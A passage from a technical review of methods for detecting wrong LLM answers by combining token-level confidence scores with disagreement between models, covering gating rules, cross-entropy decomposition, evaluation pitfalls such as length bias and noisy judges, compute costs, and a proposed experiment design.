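The two sets of results conflict less than this objection suggests. If the gate sends every question to the second model, the score becomes the average dissimilarity between the two models, which is Hamidieh and colleagues' total uncertainty with one auxiliary model. Xue and colleagues found that when the second model was stronger than the reference model, detection kept improving as the gate sent more questions. This suggests that even the most self-consistent answers were worth checking. With a weaker second model,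 detection was best when the gate sent only some of the questions, probably because that model contradicted too many right answers.

The disagreement is about which answers to check with a limited number of calls to the second model, and that depends on how many errors each group contains. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are highly self-consistent and 4 of them are wrong, while 30 are moderately consistent and 15 of them are wrong. If the second model contradicts 80% of the errors in the highly consistent group, 40 calls reveal about 3 errors. If it contradicts 60% of the errors in the moderately consistent group, 30 calls reveal 9. In this case it is better to check the moderately consistent answers, even though disagreement is a clearer signal of error among the highly consistent ones.

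With other models and questions, the opposite holds. When Ding examined GPT-4.1 on GPQA, at least 80% of the samples agreed for 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those. So about 37 of every 100 questions got a highly consistent but wrong answer. For GPT-4.1-mini with written-out reasoning, the figure is about 17. GPQA is a hard test with four options, which makes repeated wrong answers more likely than in ordinary use. On questions like these, a gate that skips consistent answers would miss many errors.

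Labelled data could settle the question for a particular system. In principle, with a lower threshold close to zero, the gate would accept almost no answers without consulting a second model. Neither group compared a gate for the middle range with a gate for self-consistent answers at the same number of calls.

A token-level score could replace the first stage, since it needs one answer instead of ten. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, show why this matters for a gate that passes some questions to a larger model. If the gate samples $k$ answers from the small model and passes on a share $r$ of the questions, it saves money only when an answer from the large model costs more than

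$$\frac{k}{1-r}$$

answers from the small one. With ten samples and 30% of questions passed on, the large model must be at least 14.3 times as expensive. With a single answer, the same formula gives 1.4.

The token score may be misleading. On synthetic arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that token confidence performed worse than chance in four measurements. A gate that accepts answers with a low $t$ would also accept every confident error. A gate that instead flags answers with a high $t$ and queries the other models about the rest can catch confident errors, but it saves few calls if the model is nearly always confident. It also flags right answers in unusual wording without checking them against the other models.

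### Training a classifier

A trained classifier learns the weights from answers labelled right or wrong. If a token score is useless on some task, the classifier can give it a weight near zero. A logistic regression on the two scores could take the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = w_0 + w_1 t + w_2 d + w_3\, t d$$

The last term lets the effect of disagreement depend on the model's confidence. Without it, a given increase in $d$ always has the same effect on the log-odds. If $w_3$ is negative, disagreement counts for more when the token score is low, as we would expect from Hamidieh and colleagues' results if token confidence behaves like self-consistency. Classifiers based on decision trees can learn such interactions without an explicit term, but they usually need more labelled answers.

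Trained combinations of one model's token scores and self-consistency already work. Adding cross-model disagreement $d$ makes them more fragile, because replacing any auxiliary model changes what a given value of $d$ means.

All 31 features in the training data for *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describe answers from one model, Mistral-7B. They include token entropy, the margin between the two most likely tokens, semantic entropy, and whether the answer changes when the question is rephrased. None compares Mistral's answers with another model's, so the paper does not test a classifier that combines token-level scores with cross-model disagreement, although its full title includes the phrase "cross-model hallucination detection".

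Their results are still a useful warning about scores from combined datasets. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on seven datasets combined, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. When they trained and tested it within single datasets, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.75. Part of this drop may come from less training data. But hallucination rates ranged from 27% to 85% between datasets, so the classifier probably scored higher on the combined data partly by recognising which dataset a question came from.

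Bera and colleagues also compared Mistral's features with Llama 3.1's and found that the averages of seven features differed by more than a factor of three. Most of the seven require access to the model's internal numbers. A classifier that uses token scores may therefore need new standardisation or retraining for each reference model.

### Using a single cross-entropy

Another approach avoids joining two scores by starting from a quantity that contains both. Let $p$ be the reference model's distribution over answers and $q$ the verifier's. The surprise of an answer is its negative log-probability. If the reference model draws the answers, the verifier's average surprise is the cross-entropy $-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$. Writing $\log q$ as $\log p - \log(p/q)$ splits it into two parts:

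$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{verifier's expected surprise}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{reference model's entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence between the models}}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the verifier gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The expected surprise is 1.47 nats, of which 0.33 comes from the entropy and 1.15 from the divergence (these sum to 1.48 because of rounding). Both parts are measured in nats, and they don't overlap.

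The sum used by Hamidieh and colleagues has the same structure. In their appendix, they derive the epistemic score from the divergence by replacing each negative logarithm with a negative similarity. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so adding the entropy cancels that term, just as adding the self-consistency score to the epistemic score cancels self-similarity. The token-level version of their total is therefore the cross-entropy, not their epistemic score plus perplexity.

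The entropy term measures the spread of the reference model's own distribution, so it need not be aleatoric. This cross-entropy averages over the reference model's distribution of answers, whereas the total uncertainty that Tomov and colleagues define averages over the true one. The two quantities differ even if the verifier's distribution is the true distribution.

Cross-model perplexity, which Gorbett and Jana introduced, is the closest practical method, but it scores only one greedy answer. That breaks the expectation. Take two reference models that both prefer answer A, with a verifier that gives A a probability of 0.95:

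| Reference model's probabilities | Expected surprise | Surprise at the greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The greedy answer is A in both cases, so the score is the same. It contains no trace of the first model's indecision. For a single answer, the identity becomes

$$-\log q(y) = -\log p(y) + \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The verifier's surprise therefore already includes the reference model's own surprise, and adding the reference model's negative log-probability would count it twice.

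One could estimate the full cross-entropy by sampling several answers from the reference model, computing each answer's total negative log-probability under the verifier, and averaging these totals. Dividing each total by the answer's token count would break the identity when answers differ in length, but leaving the totals undivided brings back length bias.

Wording causes a larger problem. The divergence between texts splits into a divergence between meanings and an average divergence in wording:

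$$D(\text{text}) = D(\text{meaning}) + D(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

In the earlier example, the divergence would be 1.15 nats whether the two answers were "Scholastic" and "It's Scholastic", which name the same publisher, or "J.K. Rowling" and "Scholastic", which really disagree. The divergence also has no upper limit. A phrase to which the verifier assigns a probability of one in a million has a surprise of 13.8 nats, even if its content is correct.

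Grouping the answers by meaning before comparing the models would remove the wording term. The comparison then requires each model's probability for every meaning, including those that only the other model produced. A meaning that the verifier never produced would have an estimated probability of zero, which makes the cross-entropy infinite unless one replaces the zero with a small positive value.

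### The closest experimental tests

No published experiment appears to have added a token-level score for one model's answer to its disagreement with other models and measured the gain. *CoE* comes closest. It groups answers by meaning and adds the models' average semantic entropy to their average divergence from their combined distribution. Using the combined distribution keeps the divergence finite. Token probabilities affect the score by weighting the answers in each group.

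| AUROC on TriviaQA | Llama and Qwen | Llama, Qwen and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy within the models | 0.666 | 0.673 |
| Divergence between the models | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| Sum of the two | 0.683 | 0.772 |

The sum had a higher AUROC than either part, by 0.02 with two models and 0.06 with three. With 200 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the evidence for a real gain is modest.

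The sum had no advantage when the system declined to answer the most uncertain questions. With three models, *CoE* lists the sum's accuracy as 0.375 on all questions and 0.437 on 95% of them. The second figure is impossible, because dropping 5% of the questions could raise accuracy to 0.395 at most. The columns for 95% and 80% are probably swapped. If so, accuracy when answering 80% of the questions was 0.437 for the sum and 0.468 for semantic entropy.

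The experiment also doesn't show what token probabilities contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a version that only counts answers. The score describes a group of models, so it doesn't identify which model's answer to doubt.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) is closer in purpose because it targets self-consistent errors, which one model repeats. It trains one probe on the reference model's internal states and another on those of a verifier that reads the same answer, then combines their outputs with an adjustable weight. This improved detection of these errors considerably, including on datasets the probes had not been trained on. The paper also reports that different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Its method supports adding a verifier to a single-model score, but it needs labelled answers and internal states, which contain far more information than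 token probabilities.

Gorbett and colleagues studied cases where two models agree, so disagreement can't reveal an error. When two models judged fixed claims as true or false, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. One score they tested for detecting these shared errors was the lower of the two models' confidences, as measured by probes on their internal states. It needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes and had an AUROC of 0.77. A detector trained on shared errors reached 0.82, but detection fell to 0.64–0.66 on unfamiliar datasets.

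That result suggests a different order for a gate, in which it first compares the models' answers and then ranks the ones they agree on by confidence. The confidence could come from token probabilities, with the less confident model's uncertainty used as the score. That uncertainty score would still be low for a misconception that both models have learned firmly.

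## How should a combined estimate be tested, and what does it cost to run?

Adding a token-level score to cross-model disagreement will probably raise AUROC by no more than a few hundredths. Flaws in the usual experiments can produce differences that large, or much larger, between scores that detect errors equally well, so the design of the test matters as much as the choice of combination rule.

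### How answer length can pass for uncertainty

To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and they usually use an automatic judge to decide. One common kind measures word overlap with a reference answer by an F1 score, which penalises extra words. If the reference is "Scholastic", the answer "Scholastic" scores 1. "Its publisher in the United States was the company Scholastic" is also correct, but only one of its ten words matches, so it scores 0.18 and a threshold of 0.3 marks it as wrong.

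Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long, so length is unrelated to correctness. The judge marks 24 of the 30 long correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes.

| Score | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| A perfect detector of wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| The perfect detector, with length to break ties | 1.00 | 0.97 |

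Response length alone looks almost as good as a perfect detector. Adding length to the perfect detector appears to improve it a great deal, even though a perfect detector can't be improved. Adding a token score such as the sum of negative log-probabilities could seem to improve a disagreement-based estimate in the same way, because that sum grows with length.

This happens in real benchmarks. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four question-answering datasets, changing only the judge. Length did about as well as proper uncertainty scores when the judge used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the judge was a language model. The paper also proved that any factor that influences both the score and the judge's errors will distort the AUROC, so length is only the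 easiest such factor to spot.

Language-model judges also agreed best with people in a check of 450 answers, each labeled by four annotators. The results from word-overlap judges depended heavily on the threshold, and a poor threshold could give nearly every answer the same label.

Using a language model as the judge creates a different risk for cross-model methods. Santilli and colleagues warn that a score may look better than it is if the same model helps to compute it and then judges the answers. A milder version of this problem could arise when the models are only from the same family. Hamidieh and colleagues had a large Llama judge the answers of five models, including a smaller Llama. If both Llamas have learned the same error, the judge may accept the smaller one's wrong answer, and low disagreement between the models then looks justified. People rarely disagreed with that judge, so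 the effect was probably small, but a judge from an unrelated family would be safer.

Length can also be a real sign of error, as it was on competition mathematics. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that answer length was among the three best scores in 31% of its question-answering comparisons, even after averaging over several language-model judges. Perplexity was among the top three in only 13%. A test of a combined estimate should therefore include length as a baseline and check whether the token score still helps once length is in the combination.

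### Noisy judges and convenient ones

Random mistakes by the judge do less damage than biased ones. If the judge flips each label with probability $p$, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. That figure is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If just 10% of the answers are wrong, the same noise reduces 0.80 to about 0.65, because half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. Noise of this kind moves every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. But with 10% of answers wrong, a true gain of 0.03 would shrink to about 0.015 and become very hard to detect.

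One run of one judge is too small a sample to average out such noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an AUROC across judges could reach 0.04, which is larger than most of the gains reported for combined scores. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten helped little more. They recommend varying the model and the prompt, computing a separate AUROC for each judge, and averaging the AUROCs.

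They also show how easily a researcher could pick a judge that makes a favourite method look better. The minimum token probability was among the top three scores in 13% of cases under the averaged judges, but in 50% with the most favourable judge for each comparison. The figure for perplexity rose from 13% to 44%, and for answer length from 31% to 56%. Researchers should therefore choose the judges before they see any results.

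Some tasks don't need a language-model judge. Unit tests can check code, and software can check whether a text obeys stated constraints. On constrained writing, language-model judges often failed to match the results of the exact check, because a valid text may look nothing like the reference. Judges would make the same mistake on a question with several right answers if they saw only one of them. For example, a model that correctly named Anna as a princess in *Frozen* would be marked wrong if the reference listed only Elsa.

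### Unequal comparisons

Methods are often compared using unequal amounts of compute. A token score from one answer may be compared with a disagreement score from ten, which uses more information about the model's behaviour as well as information from another model. A fairer baseline would average the token score over ten answers from the reference model.

Tuning on the test data can also produce false gains. If a researcher tries ten independent variants, each with a true AUROC of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.04, the best will score about 0.76 on average. Variants of one rule give similar results, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but it could still exceed the expected benefit of a token score. Pawar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing their clustering thresholds on examples they left out of the evaluation.

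Their datasets also show the problem with small test sets. The smallest had 30 questions, and every labelled answer from Llama 3.3 70B on it was a hallucination, so no AUROC could be computed. Even with 100 questions, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.05 when half of the answers are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC gain of 0.03, a test needs roughly 2,000 questions, or more than 7,000 if only a tenth of the answers are wrong. These estimates assume AUROCs near 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two being compared.

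Finally, the auxiliary models may be more accurate than the reference model. Suppose the reference model is right on 60% of the questions, and using a combined score to decline a fifth of them raises its accuracy on the rest to 70%. If one of the auxiliaries is right on 85% of all the questions, it makes more sense to use its answers. A test should therefore report each auxiliary's accuracy, and the accuracy of a majority vote, next to the AUROC.

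### A benchmark of 21 methods

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 21 uncertainty estimates on trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, accessed through its API. The paper tested 16 estimates when the models answered directly, and added five designed for reasoning when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

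Two self-consistency measures, Deg and EigV, ranked first in both settings. Deg is the average dissimilarity between one model's samples, and EigV estimates how many different meanings those samples contain. Sequence probability ranked next for direct answers but fell ten places when the models reasoned before answering. Ou and colleagues suggest that the varied length and phrasing of written reasoning adds noise to token scores.

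The methods rank very differently depending on the model and task, which the overall ranking does not show. BSDetector, the last method in the table, combines self-consistency with the model's assessment of its own answer.

| AUROC | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Deg | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, direct, Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, direct, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
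| TriviaQA, with reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval, direct, Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, with reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No ranking of the estimates holds across all the tasks, and Ielanskyi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different methods and datasets. On direct trivia answers, token scores do better than self-consistency for Qwen but much worse for Llama. Deg is strong on trivia and on mathematics with reasoning, but no better than chance on Qwen's code. For DeepSeek-V3, Deg scored 0.57 on trivia, 0.68 on mathematics and 0.41 on code. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the code scores have margins of error of about 0.05.

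The benchmark also counts some information twice when it averages its seven measures into an overall rank. Three measures concern ranking (AUROC and two related measures), three concern calibration, and one is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. That last measure is almost exactly 1 minus one of the ranking measures, the average accuracy over all levels of coverage.

Several of the measures also rise when the model becomes more accurate. Ou and colleagues report that ranking performance on GSM8K improved by 33% when the models reasoned first. But the smaller Qwen model's accuracy also rose from about 2% to about 70%, which alone would raise two of the three ranking measures. AUROC does not depend on accuracy in this way, so it is the safer measure here.

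The results for Qwen3-4B's direct answers on GSM8K look inconsistent. The figures for most methods imply that about 4% of the answers were right. At that rate, even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would average only about 17% accuracy over all levels of coverage. P(True), the self-assessment score, is listed at 38%, so its figures must come from a different set of answers and don't belong in the same ranking.

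None of the benchmark's 21 methods compares the answers of different models, so it doesn't test combining token scores with disagreement between models. Its token scores also come only from models with at most 4 billion parameters, because the tests on DeepSeek-V3 omitted those scores.

### What each estimate costs

Ou and colleagues sort methods into three classes by how much computation they need. Methods that compute statistics on an existing answer or make a single extra call are low, those that sample repeatedly are medium, and those that require training are high. They give no running times, and the medium class would include methods that draw three samples as well as methods that draw forty.

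Counting tokens gives a more precise comparison. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, each answer has 20, and the user already has one answer. Each model processes the prompt once and reuses the result for its later samples.

| Estimate | Extra tokens written | Extra tokens read | Pairs of answers to compare | Language models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities from the existing answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
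| One verifier pass | 0 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Ten samples from one model | 180 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Two samples from each of five models | 180 | 200 | 16 | 5 |

The last row is based on the total score of Hamidieh and colleagues, which needs only the similarities between the reference model's two answers and the eight others. The table leaves out the small similarity model that the two sampling methods also need.

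A model generates tokens one at a time but can process existing text in parallel, so the verifier pass is fast compared with sampling. Its advantage grows with the length of the answer. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, either sampling method generates 18,000 extra tokens, while the verifier processes 2,050. Long prompts add more computation when sampling from several models than when sampling from one. If each question comes with a 5,000-token document, four auxiliary models must process 20,000 more tokens in total than a single model that has already processed the document.

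Prices can matter more than token counts. If an answer costs 10 units from the reference model and 1 unit from an auxiliary model, nine more reference samples cost 90 units, while one more reference sample and eight auxiliary answers cost 18. With a small reference model and expensive auxiliaries, the nine reference samples cost less.

The methods also differ in waiting time, because auxiliary models can start as soon as the question arrives, whereas a verifier has to wait for the finished answer. Running five models means maintaining five systems or sending the user's question to several companies.

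### Which APIs return log-probabilities?

A token score is free only if the API returns log-probabilities. Users report that some OpenAI reasoning models and newer Gemini models don't return them. Other APIs may return fewer candidates than requested. Pawar and colleagues got only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4, which is too few to compute token entropy or the margin.

Testers should record the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the number of candidates returned, because a later version may not let them compute the same score.

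A verifier also needs log-probabilities for text it did not write. If an API returns them only for its own output, the verifier has to be an open model that the user runs, even if the reference model is closed.

### The missing experiment

A decisive test would try every combination of three options for the reference model and three options for the second model. The cells marked "open" appear to have no published test.

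| | No second model | Other models' answers | Verifier's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No score from the reference model** | Answer length, as a control | Average dissimilarity | Cross-model perplexity |
| **Token score** | Sequence probability or perplexity | Open | Open |
| **Self-consistency** | Dissimilarity between samples | Tested by Hamidieh and colleagues | Open |

The self-consistency row needs an adjustable weight because equal weights would make its middle cell identical to the top cell in that column.

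The method in every cell should score the same answer from the reference model and have the same computing budget, for example enough to generate ten answers. In the first column, all ten come from the reference model. In the second, two come from each of five models. In the third, the reference model writes five answers and a verifier of similar size reads each one, which takes about as much computation as writing five more. Token scores need no extra computation, so the top two rows of the middle column can be compared at exactly the same budget. A second round with a budget of two answers would show what a user with little money should do.

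The test questions should include some with one right answer and some with several, such as those in the ambiguous datasets, and the judge's list should contain every acceptable answer. Code and mathematics problems would provide labels without a judge. The auxiliary models should include weaker, similar and stronger ones. Researchers would fit any weights on separate questions, then also test them on a task the training data did not cover.

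To identify the best rule, it would help to divide the answers into four groups, by whether the token score $t$ and the disagreement $d$ are high or low, and to measure the error rate in each. AUROC alone would not be enough. The invented rates below show which pattern would favour which rule.

| Both low | Only $t$ high | Only $d$ high | Both high | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 55% | Add the standardised scores |
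| 5% | 7% | 7% | 60% | Multiply the scores |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 55% | Flag the answer if either score is high |
| 5% | 6% | 50% | 52% | Use disagreement alone |
| 5% | 20% | 6% | 60% | Ask other models only when $t$ is high |
| 5% | 25% | 55% | 57% | Compare answers first, then rank those that agree by $t$ |

The third column matters most for confident errors, because it contains the answers to which the reference model assigns high confidence but which other models contradict. A high error rate there would be evidence against multiplying the scores and against any gate that accepts confident answers without checking them.

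If different tasks or models produce different patterns, a trained classifier is the most defensible choice, provided it works on tasks outside its training data. If it doesn't, users would need labelled answers for each new task.

The verifier column can be tested separately by comparing cross-model perplexity alone with cross-model perplexity plus a token score. In theory, the verifier's surprisal on an answer already includes the reference model's surprisal, so the token score should add little. If cross-model perplexity does as well alone, that supports using the single cross-entropy. A clear gain from the token score would suggest that the verifier's probabilities mix up wording and content, and that the reference model's own probabilities help to separate them.

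On questions with several right answers, the error rate in the third column should fall, since models can disagree and all be right. A rule that works for questions with one right answer may then flag too many good answers to questions with several. In that case, a system would have to recognise the kind of question first, or give disagreement less weight whenever the auxiliary models also disagree among themselves.
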